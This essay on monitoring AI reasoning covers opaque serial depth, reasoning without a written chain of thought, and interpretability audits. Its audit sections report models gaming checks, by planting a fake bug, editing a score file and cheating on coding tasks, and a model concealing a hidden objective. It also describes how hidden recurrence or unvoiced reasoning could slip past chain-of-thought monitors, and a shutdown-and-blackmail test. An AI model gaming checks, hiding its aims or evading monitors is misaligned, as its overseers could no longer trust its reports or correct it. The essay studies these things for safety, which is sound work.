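A transformer can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a token. To do more, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. This is an argument for monitoring the chain of thought, because a model that needs many steps to plan something harmful should have to write some of them down. If Csordás and colleagues are right that the later layers of large models rarely build on each other's results, such a model would need to start writing after fewer steps than its number of layers suggests.

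*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes the argument more precise by defining a network's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written token. Each operation takes at most two numbers, and operations that can run at the same time don't add to the depth. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, one to add them in pairs and one to add the two sums. A neuron with four inputs has a depth of four, with one step for the multiplications, two for the sum and one for ReLU.

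They calculate an upper bound of 11,662 on the depth of Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's models with public weights. The true depth could be lower, because there may be a quicker way to compute the same function. An upper bound is still enough for the argument, since it limits what the model could do without writing. Under widely held conjectures in computer science, circuits of low depth can't solve certain planning problems unless they contain an impractically large number of operations.

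Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule for what counts as readable. The model must have learned to produce the tokens by imitating material that people can understand, and nobody may have added new kinds of output or changed the model to use the tokens as a different kind of data. By their measure, the depth of a standard transformer is roughly

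L × (4·log₂d + log₂S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of the residual stream and S is the length of the text. (Both logarithms are rounded up.) For 64 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 64 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 5,248. The depth stays the same however much the model writes within that length, because each written token ends one chain and begins another.

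Recurrence can greatly increase a model's depth. If the model in the example ran its 64 layers twice before writing each token, its depth would double to about 10,500. If it fed its internal state back into the first layer 1,000 times without writing anything, its depth would be about 5.2 million. Sheffield and colleagues report that no model with public weights and an ordinary chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, and that depth has grown slowly in recent years. Switching to hidden recurrence could therefore quickly undo the argument for reading the chain of thought.

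It isn't always obvious what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma produces text by repeatedly revising a whole block of tokens. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the upper bound on its depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if its intermediate states are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable. The measure can also be misleadingly high. Sheffield and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high depth to a flaw in their definition, which counts long chains of operations that involve very little computation.

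### How much can models do without writing?

The argument also assumes that models can't do much within the limit. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) explains why simple questions are a useful test of this. If models can't combine even two facts without writing out their reasoning, the complicated reasoning needed to cause serious harm probably has to be written out too.

Recent models can combine two facts fairly often, even when they must answer immediately. Redwood Research tested them on questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Claude Opus 4 was right on 31% of questions that combined two facts and 7% of those that combined three. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 60% and 34%. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that, without writing any reasoning, GPT-5.5 can complete about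 half of the tasks that take a person three minutes. The task length that the best models can complete at this rate has doubled roughly every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). If the trend continues, it would reach about 25 minutes by 2030.

Gurnee and colleagues could follow some of this unwritten reasoning. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate values 21 and 42, and then the answer, 49, topped the lens's ranking at successively later layers. Activation patching confirmed that the model used the values in that order. Large models can therefore carry out at least short chains of steps within their layers, even if measurements averaged over many tokens barely detect them.

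Models still seem to need text for long reasoning, but they need it less than they did.

### Why the text might not be candid

Even if a model has to write in order to reason, it doesn't have to write down everything that matters to an overseer. The text only has to contain the results that later steps need. Suppose a model needs a thousand words to analyse a data set and, when the analysis fails, decides to invent a result. That decision may take so little computation that the model could make it without writing it down, and the visible reasoning might still look thorough.

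Gurnee and colleagues found a small example of a model's text leaving out what is going on inside it. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two options, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food costs low, and wrote the start of its answer so that it picked the option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-space, but in 88% of cases the model argued for the option without voicing any objection. Someone who read only the answer would see no sign of the conflict. The researchers had forced the choice, so this isn't evidence that the model would mislead people of its own accord.

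Opaque serial depth can't show whether training has made a model's chain of thought garbled or uninformative. Sheffield and colleagues designed the measure so that developers can calculate it before training, so its value stays the same if this happens. They recommend reporting it alongside direct tests of how much the chain of thought reveals.

In September 2026, OpenAI stated that direct tests had shown a decrease in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability relative to GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Monitorability here is the extent to which a model's chain of thought reveals its misbehaviour. The model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

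Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear, though they think a deeper architecture may have contributed. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Astra's computation could still be two or three times as deep as that of OpenAI's more recent models, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. But even a threefold increase is far smaller than hidden recurrence would allow. If the chief scientist's figure is right, a chain of thought can become much less informative while the model remains nearly as dependent on text as before.

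### Inputs that nobody tested

If a model works by many narrow rules, tests check only the rules that their inputs trigger, so rare failures are easy to miss. OthelloGPT predicts an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions, so 1,000 random tests would have a 90% chance of finding none. A general algorithm seems safer because it should handle an unfamiliar input the same way as a familiar one.

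Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained on coding tasks, where it learned to get high scores by cheating. It then began to misbehave in other ways that it had not been trained to. After safety training, it behaved well in tests that resembled ordinary chat but still misbehaved when it worked on coding tasks as an agent. The Jacobian lens still picked up words like "fake" and "secretly" on ordinary coding prompts, though less strongly than before the safety training, and found no such signal on other prompts. An auditor who tried only chat prompts could have missed the problem in both the model's behaviour and its activations.

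A single general mechanism active only during coding would produce the same results in these tests, so they don't show that the model was a collection of heuristics. There is also some evidence for general mechanisms. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in the J-space, the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent all changed, as one would expect if several operations read a shared variable. But across 16 operations on countries, months, animals and numbers, swapping gave the intended answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger swap. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Either the model handles numbers differently or the lens doesn't find the right directions for them.

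The argument's weakest point is its assumption that carrying over to unfamiliar inputs is good. A general algorithm for pursuing the wrong goal will also work on those inputs, while a collection of narrow rules might fail. For example, when a model learned to cheat on coding tasks, its misbehaviour spread well beyond what it was trained to do. Knowing that a model uses a general algorithm is therefore a reason to trust its competence, but people also need to know what the model uses it for.

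### What interpretability has found in audits

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained the model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the networks that score a model's responses during training (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*). For example, it learned to add chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly preferred this, and it concealed its objective from users. Teams who didn't know the objective then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. Amodei reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that several teams succeeded and that some of them used interpretability tools productively. This shows that the tools can help auditors find a hidden objective, but it doesn't show that the teams needed them.

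Gurnee and colleagues later applied their lens to the same model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens even on unrelated prompts, such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, or when they used the ordinary logit lens on the model that had it. The result is impressive, but the researchers already knew the objective and had chosen the two words to look for. A blind auditor would have seen them in a list with ordinary words like "chat" and "assistant", and would have had to realise that they mattered.

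Gurnee and colleagues also examined transcripts from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where, as in any real audit, the answer wasn't known in advance. In one transcript, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to plant a fake one. The lens picked up "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" before its text contained any word suggesting deception. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file of scores, and the lens picked up "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In both cases an auditor could already see from the model's actions that something was wrong. The lens mainly added evidence that the model represented its actions as deceptive, which makes an innocent mistake less likely.

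The lens also helped explain why Opus 4.5 left fabricated search results out of an answer. An auditor had given it the results, which claimed that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. While the model was reading them, the lens showed words like "fake" and "injection", so it apparently left them out because it had recognised an attempt to manipulate it, rather than to hide bad news about its developer. This doesn't explain why the model invented some good news about interpretability instead.

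Interpretability can also help show whether a good test result means what it seems to. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated J-space directions for words such as "fictional" and "scenario", that share fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). In most of the others it still refused for ethical reasons, so its good behaviour depended only partly on recognising the test. The 7% isn't an estimate of how often the model would attempt blackmail in reality, because nobody uses the model with those directions removed. But an auditor who saw only that the model never attempted blackmail would have had no reason to suspect that its behaviour depended even partly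 on recognising the test.

None of these audits can rule out a hidden objective. Gurnee and colleagues accept that some strategic reasoning may bypass the J-space, and that some of the lens's readings make no sense to them.

### A brain scan or one test among several?

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, hopes for much more from interpretability. He wants it to work something like an MRI scan for AI, which would very probably reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, along with many other problems. He argues that studying behaviour alone is unreliable for detecting deception, because a deceptive model may behave well whenever someone is checking. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he was willing to bet strongly on an AI MRI within five to ten years. He acknowledged that much work remained. Researchers had found about 30 million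 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

Others treat interpretability as one source of evidence among several. Gurnee and colleagues describe their lens as an incomplete but useful addition to other auditing methods. OpenAI similarly uses monitoring as an extra layer of protection behind its main effort to train models to behave well. Amodei also expects developers to combine scans with other methods, so the disagreement is mostly about how much they could learn from a clean scan.

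How much trust a clean scan justifies depends on how many problems the scan would miss. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a scan finds 95% of such objectives and never raises a false alarm. A clean scan then lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If the scan finds only 60%, the chance is still about 4%. Nobody knows the detection rate for the models people use, and the auditing game doesn't establish it, because researchers planted that objective and a naturally occurring one might be harder to find.

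Until the detection rate is much higher, it makes sense to combine methods. A second check that also finds 60% of hidden objectives would lower the chance from about 4% to 1.7%, provided the two checks miss different models. As with any ensemble, the benefit disappears if they make the same mistakes. A monitor of the J-space and a monitor of the chain of thought both look for things the model can put into words, so both might miss a habit that it never puts into words.
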